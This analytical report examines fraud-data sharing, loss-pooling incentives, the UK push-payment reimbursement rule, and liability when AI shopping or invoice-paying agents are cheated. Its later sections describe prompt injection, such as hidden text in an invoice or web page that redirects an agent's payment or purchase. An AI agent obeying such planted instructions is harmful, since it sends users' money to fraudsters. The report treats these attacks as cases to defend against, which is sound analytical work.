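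The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen groups of accounts that the method had flagged. In 59, more than half the accounts had already been identified as illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and two had nothing to do with laundering. This result is encouraging because the method worked on real payments at a very large scale. But a group with one illicit account could consist mostly of innocent people, and the sample doesn't show how many launderers the method missed. It also doesn't show what each firm would have found alone, so we can't tell how much pooling helped.

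*Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) compares a shared model with models that each trained on part of the data, using a public set of 284,807 card payments. The shared model caught 91% of frauds, while the separate models caught 68% on average. But the ten "banks" were portions of this one dataset, with about 28,000 payments each on average. Most real banks have far more, so much of the gain may have come from recombining data that the study had split up.

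In May 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026) announced a trial in which five banks were pooling past transactions to train scam-detection models. The banks disguise account numbers so that only the bank that supplied a number can recognise it. *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the trial was still running in November and that the authority will start designing a permanent system in early 2027. The announcements so far give no detection rates.

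India has gone further in deploying shared tools. By July 2026, 29 banks had adopted MuleHunter.AI, a system for finding mule accounts, and seven had joined a pilot of a broader shared platform, according to TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). These numbers show that banks are willing to take part, but don't measure how much fraud they caught as a result.

### How far to trust company figures

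Company claims, such as Visa's that it has prevented billions in fraud, are reasonable evidence that scoring payments is useful but poor evidence of how much pooling helps, because they don't separate the value of other banks' data from the value of a good model.

A fairer test would run two versions of a model on the same live payments, one with pooled data and one without, with both set to raise the same number of alarms. Neither version would block payments during the test, so the bank could wait for complaints and see which version's alarms were more often correct. Roth and colleagues recommend this kind of silent trial as the next step for their system.

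The test should count money as well as cases. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) advises banks to ask how many fraudulent dollars a model flags on each type of payment. Suppose a bank suffers 95 frauds of $100 and five of $20,000. A model that catches all the small frauds and none of the large ones finds 95% of the cases but less than 9% of the money.

Comparing members' losses with those of other banks can mislead too. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), an abstract about a British data-sharing scheme, says criminals move to weaker providers when one bank improves its defences. If a member and an outsider each lose $100,000 a month, and pooling drives $20,000 of fraud from the member to the outsider, the member now loses a third less than the outsider, though total losses haven't changed. Measuring losses across a whole country avoids this problem,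 but a fall may have several other causes, as in Thailand.

### What operators could expect

The banking results suggest that pooling data would help operators most against exploiters who spread their activity over several agents. A seller's scheme to take $3 from each of ten operators' agents resembles the laundering schemes for which Hertha's payment system was most useful. Pooling should also help when operators have seen different tricks, as the artificial banks had in Roth and colleagues' experiment. It should help less when all the warning signs are in one deal.

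None of the percentages apply directly to AI agents. Hertha left out business accounts, and shopping agents buy mostly from businesses. Its payment system also recorded every transfer between the eight banks, whereas a consortium of operators would have only the deals that members reported. If three of the ten operators stayed out, their part of the pattern would be missing.

Getting labels would probably be the main difficulty, since most overpayments would go unreported. A shared model trained only on complaints would get better at detecting fake shops but hardly any better at detecting sellers who overcharge.

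Operators could create the missing labels by reviewing a random sample of deals. Suppose 0.5% of deals involve exploitation, and staff at each of ten operators check 1,000 deals a month against market prices. If they recognise every case, each operator would find about five a month, and all ten together would find about 600 a year. That is far fewer than the nearly one million labelled frauds behind Falcon, but it might be enough to train a simple model or test an existing one. Random checks would also reveal losses that no score had flagged.

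Disagreement about what counts as exploitation would also weaken a shared model. If one operator labels a seller's question about the budget as a warning sign and another doesn't, federated learning could average their opposite weights to roughly zero, and the question would have almost no effect on the shared model's predictions. Operators would avoid this by pooling facts instead, such as the price paid and the market price at the time.

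## Why would a firm report its losses to rivals?

An operator that discovers a new trick has usually just lost money to it, and reporting the trick won't bring the money back. Reporting also takes staff time and may embarrass the operator, while the benefit goes to other operators, including its competitors.

### A warning that nobody sends

Suppose twenty operators run shopping agents, and one of them loses money to a new kind of fake shop. It has already fixed its own agent. A report would save each of the other 19 operators an expected $500, or $9,500 in total. Preparing it costs $200, mostly for staff to collect the evidence and remove customers' details. The group would be $9,300 better off, but the operator that writes the report would be $200 worse off, so it doesn't write one, and neither would any of the others in its place.

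The other 19 could pay $11 each for the report, which would raise $209 and cover the cost. But they can't judge a warning before they read it, and afterwards they have no reason to pay. A fixed fee for every report would avoid this problem, but it would also reward operators for sending trivial reports. The intelligence records that British banks exchanged in 2025 were associated with savings of only about £5 each, so paying $200 for each record like those would cost far more than it saved.

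The operators could also share their losses. If they split the total equally, each pays 5% of it. A warning that prevents $9,500 of losses then saves the reporter $475, so it sends the warning and comes out $275 ahead.

Unfortunately, an operator under full pooling also pays only 5% of its own losses, which makes it careless. If a check costs $500 and would prevent a $1,000 loss, an operator that bore the whole loss would pay for the check. Under full pooling, the check would save the operator only $50, so it would skip the check and leave the others to pay the remaining $950.

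The operators can compromise by pooling part of each loss:

| Share of each loss pooled | Reporter saves | After the $200 cost | Share of its own losses an operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$200 | 100% |
| 25% | $119 | −$81 | 76% |
| 43% | $204 | +$4 | 59% |
| 100% | $475 | +$275 | 5% |

Reporting becomes profitable once the operators pool just over 42% of each loss. Each operator then bears about 60% of its own losses, made up of the 58% outside the pool and a twentieth of the pooled part. The $500 check now saves the operator about $600, so it pays for the check. It would still skip a $700 check that prevented the same $1,000 loss, so pooling still leads to some carelessness.

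In general, if there are *n* operators, a report costs *c* and a warning saves each of the others *L*, then reporting pays when the pooled share is greater than

*nc* / ((*n* − 1)*L*)

At exactly that share, an operator bears 1 − *c*/*L* of its own losses, however many operators there are. Making reports cheaper is therefore very useful. If software could prepare a report for $50, operators would need to pool only about 11% of each loss, and each would bear 90% of its own. If a report cost $600, even full pooling would not make reporting worthwhile for the operator, though the others would still save $9,500.

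Pooling also gives operators a reason to exaggerate their losses. With 43% of losses pooled, an operator that invented a $1,000 loss would collect about $400 from the others. The operators would need to check claims, which would add to the cost.

### Why lenders share

Lenders have long shared information about borrowers. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005) reports that fewer than 20% of the countries surveyed had a private credit bureau before 1950, and that over 60% had one by about 2000. Most of these lenders compete with one another, and each bears its own losses.

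*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models banks that each know their local borrowers but nothing about people who arrive from elsewhere. If the banks exchange records, each can lend to newcomers as safely as to its existing customers. In this model, banks share more when borrowers move often, when borrowers differ a lot from one another, when the credit market is large and when information technology improves. They share less when they fear that new competitors will enter the market.

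A hypothetical bank gets loan applications from 100 newcomers a year. Knowing each newcomer's record is worth $50 to the bank, or $5,000 in total. To get those records, it must share its own customers' records, which helps rivals lure away its best customers and costs it $4,000 a year. Sharing therefore leaves the bank $1,000 a year better off. With only 50 newcomers, the records would be worth $2,500, and sharing would lose the bank money. Even with 100 newcomers, it would lose money if a new competitor could use the shared records to take another $2,000 of business.

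Some evidence supports the role of mobility. Jappelli and Pagano found that credit bureaus issue more reports per person in countries where people move house often, such as the United States, Canada, Australia and Sweden. These are also rich countries with large credit markets, so mobility may not be the main reason.

A bank would still prefer to read other banks' records without supplying its own. Credit bureaus prevent this by requiring lenders who use their data to contribute their own. Jappelli and Pagano note that lenders who withhold data or supply inaccurate data face penalties ranging from fines to loss of access.

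Reciprocity could work for the twenty operators too. If each operator is the first victim once in twenty tricks, an operator that always reports spends $200 and receives 19 warnings worth $9,500 in total. Hiding its loss would save the $200, but if the others would expel it on finding out, it would risk about $9,300 over the next twenty tricks. Hiding a loss therefore pays only if the chance of discovery is below roughly 2%. This is encouraging because reciprocity needs no pooling of losses and leaves every operator fully responsible for its own. However, the others must have some chance of finding out. They might find out if a fake shop's victims complain in public, but they would probably never learn that an operator's agents had overpaid for phones.

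Sharing can also discourage defaults and cheating. When banks tell one another about defaults, a borrower who defaults on one loan pays higher interest at every bank, so borrowers try harder to repay. A seller might treat one operator's agents better if cheating them meant losing sales to the other nineteen. The operator that reports would benefit too. An exploiter who attacks the operators one after another would have reason to leave the one that always reports until last, because its report would stop the trick from working on the others.

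### When the information is about attacks

Competition affects the sharing of information about attacks differently from the sharing of information about customers. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms that decide how much to spend on security and how much to tell each other about breaches, and then set their prices.

A firm that tells a rival about a breach risks losing customers if the news leaks. It also helps the rival, whose customers feel safer knowing that the rival learns from other firms' breaches. But as demand for the rival's product grows, the rival raises its price, which lets the first firm charge more too. In the model, a firm shares information because of this effect on prices.

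The result is easiest to see in a simplified case. Let *s* be the amount a firm shares, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, and suppose leaks cost it *αs*² in lost demand. For a given level of security spending *t*, each firm shares

*s* = *b*₂*dt* / (4*αb*₁)

as long as this is less than 1. Here *d* measures how much a firm's sharing raises demand for its rival's product, *b*₂ how strongly a firm's sales depend on its rival's price, and *b*₁ how strongly they depend on its own.

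The firms share nothing if sharing has no effect on the rival's demand (*d* is zero) or scares customers away from both firms (*d* is negative). If leaks become twice as harmful, the firms share half as much. If their products become closer substitutes, *b*₂ rises and they share more. In the full model, larger firms also share more, and firms that share more spend more on security.

Customers may not welcome all of this, since part of the firms' gain comes from higher prices. The firms also still share less than would be best for society, so a public body would have to offer them an extra incentive to share more.

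The results also depend on customers noticing and rewarding security. An earlier model by Gordon and colleagues, which Gal-Or and Ghose discuss, covers costs but leaves out this effect on demand. In that model, a firm that learns from its rival's breaches may spend less on its own security, and both firms may end up spending too little.

The credit model and the security model seem to disagree about competition. Fear of competitors discourages banks from sharing in the credit model, while closer competition encourages firms to share in Gal-Or and Ghose's security model. The results differ because rivals can use a bank's records to identify customers worth taking, whereas a breach report mostly helps them avoid a breach.

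A consortium of operators could use this distinction to decide what to collect. A warning about a fake shop or a hidden instruction is like a breach report and reveals little about the operator's business. A list of reliable sellers, or of what customers usually pay, is more like a bank's records. Operators would probably be more willing to share the warnings. They would also be more willing to share if reports were confidential, because a public report that an agent had been cheated might put people off shopping agents in general.

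An operator would have less reason to tell rivals about a lawful bargaining tactic used against its agents than about a fraud, even if the tactic cost everyone more. If it discovers how sellers learn its agents' budgets, for example, it can fix the problem and then advertise that its agents get better prices. It would lose that advantage by telling its rivals.

Neither model has been tested on operators of AI agents, and Gal-Or and Ghose's is purely theoretical. Rival lenders have shared records through credit bureaus for decades, but each bank needs the others' records every time a stranger applies for a loan. Operators would need each other's warnings that often only if exploiters frequently moved between them.

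### Attaching money to the report

Card payments solve much of the reporting problem because reporting fraud is how cardholders and issuers get their money back. A cardholder has to dispute a fraudulent payment to get a refund, and the issuer has to send the acquirer a claim to recover the money through a chargeback. These disputes also supply labels for fraud models.

In the example of the twenty operators, an operator would file the $200 report even without pooling if doing so recovered $300 of its loss. But someone has to provide the $300, and operators won't file claims for losses they haven't noticed.

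Rules about who pays for fraud can also change what firms spend on prevention. In October 2015, the main US card networks changed who was liable for counterfeit card fraud in most shops. If the card had a chip but the shop's terminal could read only the magnetic stripe, the loss moved from the issuer to the acquirer, which generally passed it to the shop. The issuer kept the loss if it had not put a chip in the card. This gave even shops that had not suffered fraud a reason to buy chip terminals. The change did not protect online payments, where no terminal reads the chip.

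### The UK reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, a similar principle has applied to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in the UK. The victim's bank must normally refund an eligible victim within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half. Under the earlier voluntary code, the victim's bank usually paid if it had signed up, and the receiving bank generally paid nothing.

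Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) is the most detailed study of the rule so far. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule for most transfers, commissioned the study. The consultancy interviewed 25 organisations, surveyed others, and collected data from 23 payment firms that handle about 95% of transfers on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers.

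The evaluation compares the first year under the rule with April to December 2023, before banks had the final details. It dates each scam by when the victim paid and includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent months don't look better just because some reports haven't come in yet. It also allows for the usual summer peak in fraud.

On this basis, losses were lower by 21%, or £73 million a year. Fraud also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. Victims recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54%.

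The firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The firms' total refunds did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule applied to every firm at about the same time, so Frontier Economics had no control group, and the fall could have other causes. For example, a law that took effect on 30 October 2024 gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments, and more banks began checking payees' names that month. But fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the rule's effect was larger than the 21% fall.

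The best evidence for the rule comes from comparing firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, reduced it by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%, and some didn't reduce it at all. The pattern was similar for fraud sent by firms' customers. The five worst firms reduced it by 43% to 88%, while results at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

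This is what we would expect if firms responded to the prospect of paying. Some firms returning to normal after an unusually bad 2023 could also produce this pattern, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much fraud as the best, relative to their payments, which is too large a gap for one bad year to explain.

The interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code feared that its annual losses would rise to £15 million or £20 million, so its chief executive led a review of its defences. The firm added new detection models and began holding risky payments for investigation. Its losses were about half the forecast. Firms that already refunded victims described smaller changes, but one said the rule had strengthened the case for monitoring incoming payments, which now exposed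 it to a new cost.

The regulator has also tried publicity, and since October 2023 has published figures comparing how much fraud the largest banking groups handle and how much they refund. Firms used them to compare themselves with competitors, but few said the figures had led them to act, and there was no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. A consortium that merely ranked its members by losses might therefore achieve little, especially if only the members saw the ranking.

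The 21% fall depends on how the losses are dated. Frontier Economics also grouped them by when victims claimed, leaving out investment scams, which people often take a long time to report. On that basis, claims were about 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. That estimate assumes that claims from October to December matched those from July to September, which may overstate them. But UK Finance's figures, which are dated by when banks closed each claim, show a 21% rise over the same period. Although some of these claims concern older scams, the rise is a reason for caution about the fall.

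The fall may not have lasted, either. Scam payments fell from an average of about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but reached 44,600 in June 2025. Many of the new payments were for small purchase scams, and some fraudsters had begun asking victims for several small payments to avoid triggering fraud alerts. Business Quarter reported a rise in APP losses for the first half of 2026. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

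Some of the fraud has probably moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those to foreign accounts and cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses on payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, its net effect would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after adding £18 million for scams that victims have yet to report. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and the £73 million estimate largely takes them into account.

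When the Payment Systems Regulator announced the results, it attributed the whole £73 million fall to the policy. Frontier Economics concludes only that the policy caused at least part of the fall, which the evidence supports better.

### Did people become careless?

Frontier Economics found no evidence that people took more risks because they expected a refund, as critics of the rule had worried they would. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been too careless, and confirmed false claims made up 0.5%. Some firms suspected more false claims than they could prove.

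This is only weak reassurance for a pool of operators. In a January 2025 survey, just 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and people can't become careless because of a refund they haven't heard of. Operators, however, would know exactly how much of each loss they had to bear, and they could act on that knowledge in every purchase at once, for example by removing a slow check from all their agents.

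### More prevention, but little more sharing

The evaluation of the UK rule mostly shows firms improving their own defences. Twenty of the 23 firms strengthened their systems for monitoring outgoing payments, while far fewer reported new data sharing. The rule is therefore not good evidence that splitting losses gets firms to share data.

There was some progress. The victim's bank must now notify the receiving bank within two hours of a claim, and one industry group said this had helped "a little bit" in disrupting mule accounts. Smaller firms also became more involved in joint work against fraud. But Frontier Economics found that real-time sharing between firms was still limited. A small firm described blocking suspected fraudsters who then opened one account after another elsewhere, and called the problem "endless". Firms gave three reasons for the lack of progress:

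- Sharing is worth little until most firms take part.
- Smaller firms may pay more to set it up than they expect to gain.
- Attempts to make it compulsory have stalled.

Some firms may have pooled information indirectly. Twelve used outside companies to profile customers or payments, and those companies may combine what they learn from several clients, though the evaluation doesn't measure this.

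The rule's design helps explain the result. Suppose a customer of bank A sends money to a mule's account at bank B. The banks split the refund, so both benefit if B closes the account quickly. If the mule then opens an account at bank C, a warning to C would mostly protect C and the customers of other banks. B would gain only if its own customers paid the mule, and A would gain only a little. In the twenty-operator pool, by contrast, every member pays part of every loss, so the reporter benefits whichever member the warning protects.

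On this evidence, splitting each loss between the two firms involved gives them a good reason to prevent fraud but only a weak reason to warn others. Operators that want warnings would need to pool losses more widely, enforce reciprocity or make reporting almost free.

### Charging the firm that hosts the fraudster

The UK rule, however, makes the bank that hosts the mule account pay, which a mutual pool can't do. That bank can see the most about the account, so it is often best placed to stop the fraud.

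For example, a fake shop might be set to take $1,000 from an operator's agent. The shop's acquirer could expose it with a $300 background check, while the operator would have to spend $900 on investigation to be equally sure. If the operator belongs to a twenty-member pool that covers all its losses, each member loses $50 and the acquirer has no reason to do the check. If the acquirer has to pay half the loss, it will do the $300 check to avoid losing $500, and the check will prevent the $1,000 loss.

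A pool of operators only moves losses among the victims. To charge an acquirer, or a marketplace that lists fake shops, the operators would need a contract with it or a rule that binds it. Chargebacks already pass losses to the acquirer for many card purchases. It is less certain whether the UK rule covers transfers made by an agent.

When exploitation is lawful, there may be nobody who can be made to cover the loss. The UK rule excludes disputes about the quality or terms of a purchase, and an honest shop that charges an agent $510 for a $500 phone can keep the money. Operators could still share such losses among themselves, but they would have to agree on a fair price for each purchase, and for a $10 loss, reaching that agreement would probably cost more than $10.

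## Who bears the loss when an AI agent is cheated?

Suppose a small British firm lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails the firm a £900 invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, describes this hypothetical case, apart from the exact amount. The owner clicked on nothing suspicious and never approved the payment. UK law offers two routes to a refund, but neither clearly covers the firm.

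### The invoice case in UK law

The firm could claim the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and banks promptly refund unauthorised ones. But a payer can consent in advance, without approving each payment. The firm knowingly let the agent pay its invoices, so the bank can argue that the firm had consented to this payment.

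The firm can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not whoever hid an instruction in an email. As RUSI points out, permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. The rules don't make clear which permission a customer gives when setting up an agent. A written limit would strengthen the firm's argument, although software that enforced the limit would have blocked the payment.

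Alternatively, the firm could claim under the reimbursement rule for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which covers very small businesses as well as consumers and charities. The rule applies when a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying the wrong person. Here the fraudster manipulated software, and the rules don't settle whether deceiving a firm's agent amounts to deceiving the firm. The firm can argue that it does, while the bank can answer that nobody deceived the owner, who made no decision about this payment.

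Who ends up paying the £900 depends on which arguments succeed:

| Reading of the law | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The firm's consent did not cover this payment | The firm's bank |
| The firm consented, and deceiving its agent counts as deceiving the firm | The firm's bank and the fraudster's bank, usually £450 each |
| The firm consented, and deceiving its agent does not count | The firm |

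If the owner had glanced at the invoice and pressed "approve", the fraudster would have deceived a person, and the firm would have a much better claim under the APP rule, although the fraud and the loss would be the same. Operators might therefore add an approval button that customers press without reading, which could preserve the customers' right to a refund without preventing any fraud.

### The US and the EU

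Regulation E is the main US federal protection for electronic payments. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority. The rule protects only consumers, so the small firm couldn't use it.

FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, considers a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. She gave the agent access to her account, so the payment probably counts as authorised and Regulation E would not protect her. A consumer whose agent followed a hidden instruction might have a better case, because she never gave the fraudster any authority. FBT Gibbons says no regulator has yet addressed this gap in the rule.

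Some banks are using their contracts to put the loss on customers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for everything done by anyone they had authorised to use their accounts, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. The bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) adds that from 24 November, it may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The bank may also block such tools.

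Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that several other large US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect payments by agents to test consumer protection law.

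The UK's 2017 regulations put an EU directive into national law, so EU countries also consider whether the payer consented. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new regulation under which banks would refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank. That wouldn't help the firm with the forged invoice, because the fraudster posed as a supplier. The agreement would also make online platforms compensate banks for refunds if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it, which could matter for fake shops. In July 2026, Visa (2026) announced live purchases by AI agents in Europe and said they met European requirements, but it did not say who would pay if an agent were cheated.

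The user's rights also depend on how the agent pays. The x402 system uses stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. It settles payments instantly and has no chargebacks. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen funds, but FBT Gibbons notes that they usually do so only when a court or the police ask. A seller who persuades an agent to pay through x402 instead of by card removes the user's right to dispute the payment. Operators could prevent this by letting their agents pay unfamiliar sellers only by card.

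### What payment firms have promised

American Express has gone furthest. In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by the errors of registered AI agents. It promised this for the future, without giving a date. The conditions appear in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*:

- The cardholder has a US credit card issued by American Express.
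- The agent is registered with the company and uses its software kit.
- The agent has sent the company a statement of what the cardholder wanted, which the cardholder has authenticated.
- The cardholder has first tried to return the purchase, where possible.

A purchase that departs from the cardholder's stated wishes can then qualify for a full refund. If a user authorises white basketball shoes in size 9 and hidden text on a page makes the agent buy black sandals, the promise would probably cover the purchase. But if the hidden text steers the agent to an overpriced pair of the requested shoes, the purchase still matches the request. Asking for the "best" pair might not help, because American Express may reject claims based on subjective words and gives "best" as an example.

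The protection is nevertheless a useful model, because American Express could reduce the losses it pays for. It decides which agents to register, and it deals directly with both cardholder and merchant, so it could notice that one agent or one shop was causing many claims. It has little experience to go on so far, as Luke Gebb, who runs the project, suggested to Fortune (2026) that agents had made few purchases.

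Visa released its framework for agents' payments on 18 April (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's rules now require identity checks and a token that replaces the card number. These rules help show that an approved agent made a payment, but they don't settle who pays if the agent chose a dishonest seller. Visa's own consultants, in a paper on agents' payments, list liability among the areas where the industry still needs new models.

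Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents. Eco, a payments vendor, says Mastercard's agent payments follow its usual rules for tokens, under which the card issuer bears fraud losses if the token is valid and the payment stayed within the user's limits, and cardholders can still dispute charges. But FBT Gibbons says that anyone applying Mastercard's rules to agents has to infer who bears the loss from rules written for other purposes.

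Card networks divide payments into those the cardholder starts and those a merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. They expect the cardholder to take part in the first kind and require the second to link back to a payment the cardholder authenticated. When an agent chooses a new shop a week after receiving its instructions, the cardholder is absent and there may be no earlier payment to that shop, so the payment lacks the usual proof that the cardholder approved it.

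The ordinary dispute process should still work in simple cases. If an agent pays a fake shop by card and nothing arrives, the user can report non-delivery without having to prove who chose the shop. Disputes about the agent's choice are harder to settle. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight after misinterpreting a request to spend under $500 on travel. Settling that dispute would require evidence of what the user asked for and why the agent chose that flight, which the dispute system doesn't yet collect. The mandates described earlier could provide a record of the request, but not of the agent's reasons.

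### What banks and agent makers want

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for shopping by AI agents. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said customers were enthusiastic about the technology but worried about losing money to scams, and that people were "not sure whether they will be protected" or whom to ask for help. They warned that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

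The proposals that Reuters lists include mandatory disclosure when an agent is involved in a purchase, more transparency in agents' decisions, data safeguards, free choice between services, and systems that work together. Disclosure would be particularly useful for a fraud data consortium, since banks can't count frauds against agents if they can't tell which payments agents made. However, the list doesn't include a rule for dividing losses.

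RUSI reports that in October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". In his view, a customer who lets an outside agent into an account may take on losses that the bank would otherwise bear.

Companies that make agents have emphasised controlling payments more than refunding them. Under the protocol OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, the agent never sees the user's card details and can make only the payment the user authorised. The shop remains the official seller and handles the order (tianpan.co, *The Agent With Your Credit Card*, 2026), so a user with faulty goods would complain to the shop. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, Google's head of payments calls systems like Verifiable Intent "a natural accelerator for scaling agentic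 commerce".

These controls would stop a thief from reusing a card number elsewhere but, as Mastercard acknowledges, an agent's credentials can be valid even when the purchase isn't what the user intended.

### Who could prevent the loss?

No single party is best placed to stop every kind of exploitation:

| Loss | Who could best prevent it | Who else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fake shop | The shop's bank, by checking the owner before letting the shop take cards | A marketplace, by removing the shop; the operator, by checking the site |
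| Invoice with changed bank details | The operator, by comparing them with the supplier's saved details | The payer's bank, by checking the name; the fraudster's bank, by closing the account |
| Hidden instruction in a listing | The operator and the model's developer | A marketplace, by scanning its listings |
| Lawful overpayment | The operator, by comparing prices | The user, by setting a tighter limit |
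| Repeated swaps that drain money | The operator, by keeping a record of past trades | The user, by setting a total budget |

The operator appears in every row because it controls the agent's instructions, memory and checks. The user can do much less. She can set a budget or a list of approved shops, but if she has to inspect each page for hidden text, the agent saves her little or no work.

The model's developer can make every operator's agents harder to fool by training the model to ignore instructions in web pages. But it may never learn of an operator's losses, and it can't easily tell whether the model or the operator's set-up was to blame. In the scam-website tests described earlier, adding a one-sentence warning greatly reduced deception, so an operator that omitted such a warning would share the blame. This argument no longer applies when the same company develops the model and runs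 the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### Testing rules for sharing the loss

A good rule should make the party that pays want both to prevent losses and to report them. The obvious candidates do unevenly on these two points:

| Who pays | Could it prevent the loss? | Would it gain from reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Only partly, by setting limits | No, unless a report brings a refund |
| Operator | Often | No, and it may want to hide losses its users haven't noticed |
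| Payer's bank | Partly, by holding unusual payments | Yes, if a claim recovers some of the money |
| Seller's bank | Often, for fake shops and mule accounts | Only a little, since a warning mostly protects other banks' customers |
| Operator and seller's bank, half each | Often, from both sides | The operator would, once the user knows about the loss |
| Pool of operators | Often, though each has less reason to try | Yes, because every member saves when a warning works |

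Splitting fraud losses between the operator and the bank that receives the money looks promising. Suppose an operator's agents pay 20 forged invoices a month, each for £900, for a total loss of £18,000. The operator could spend £6,000 a month comparing bank details and prevent 15 of these frauds, worth £13,500. The receiving banks could spend £2,000 a month monitoring new accounts and prevent the other five, worth £4,500.

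| Who pays for fraud | Precautions taken | Remaining fraud | Fraud plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | None | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Operator | Operator's check | £4,500 | £10,500 |
| Receiving banks | Banks' monitoring | £13,500 | £15,500 |
| Operator and receiving banks, half each | Both | £0 | £8,000 |

With an equal split, the operator saves £6,750 by spending £6,000, and the banks save £2,250 by spending £2,000. In practice, an operator might also pay for the check when users bear the loss, to avoid losing customers.

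The equal split works here because each precaution saves more than twice its cost. If the operator's check cost £7,000, the operator would skip it, even though it would prevent £13,500 in losses. In general, a firm that bears a share *s* of the loss gains financially from a precaution costing *c* only if it prevents losses greater than *c*/*s*. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss will therefore skip any precaution that doesn't save more than ten times its cost. This is a reason not to divide each loss among all six parties who might have helped prevent it.

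The equal split also gives the operator a reason to file a claim. If it has refunded a user £900 and can recover £450 from the receiving bank, a claim that takes £50 of staff time leaves it £400 better off. But, as under the UK rule, a claim sent only to that bank doesn't warn anyone else. Operators and banks could agree that banks will pay only claims filed through a shared database. Each claim would then also warn the database's other users, much as card disputes supply fraud labels, at almost no extra cost.

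The receiving banks would have to agree to this arrangement, and it would also have to cover firms that run their own agents. If the small firm in the invoice case had built its own agent, it would be both user and operator, so it would lose £450 under a rule that made operators pay half.

It is harder to make operators pay for losses that users haven't noticed. Suppose an operator finds that a hidden instruction made its agent spend £900 on the wrong software licence. If it tells the user, it has to pay half the loss, £450. If it keeps quiet, it pays only if the user finds out. A discount for reporting would help. For example, the operator could pay 20% of any loss it reported first and 50% of any loss the user discovered. If *p* is the chance that the user finds out, hiding a loss costs the operator 0.5*p* of the loss on average, so reporting is cheaper when *p* is above 40%. For losses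 that users almost never discover, even a generous discount wouldn't be enough, so someone would have to inspect the operator's records.

### Overpayments that nobody claims

When an agent overpays in a lawful sale, usually nobody makes a claim, because a user like the buyer of the $510 phone rarely finds out. Even if she did, her claim might not fit any dispute category. Chargebacks911, which sells card dispute services, notes that when an agent makes a poor purchase, everyone involved can reasonably argue that nothing went wrong. According to The Paypers, the company also argues that the dispute system assumes a person decided to buy.

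Since the shop can lawfully keep the extra $10, any refund would have to come from the operator, which could have compared prices. But if the operator had to refund every overpayment it found, it would save money by not looking for them.

A rule based on refunds would therefore produce a misleading record of losses. Suppose a fake shop takes $1,000 from each of 20 users, or $20,000 in total, while a lawful seller who has learned how an agent bargains overcharges 10,000 users by $10 each, or $100,000 in total. Nearly all the fake shop's victims would file claims, but almost none of the seller's customers would, even if they were entitled to. A consortium that learned only from claims would warn its members about the fake shop but miss the seller, who caused the larger loss.

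The random price checks suggested earlier would avoid this, as long as operators could report the results without admitting that they owe anyone money. An operator could still promise customers a refund if its agent overpaid. That might attract business, but the promise would be hard to keep for goods without a clear market price, such as used cars.

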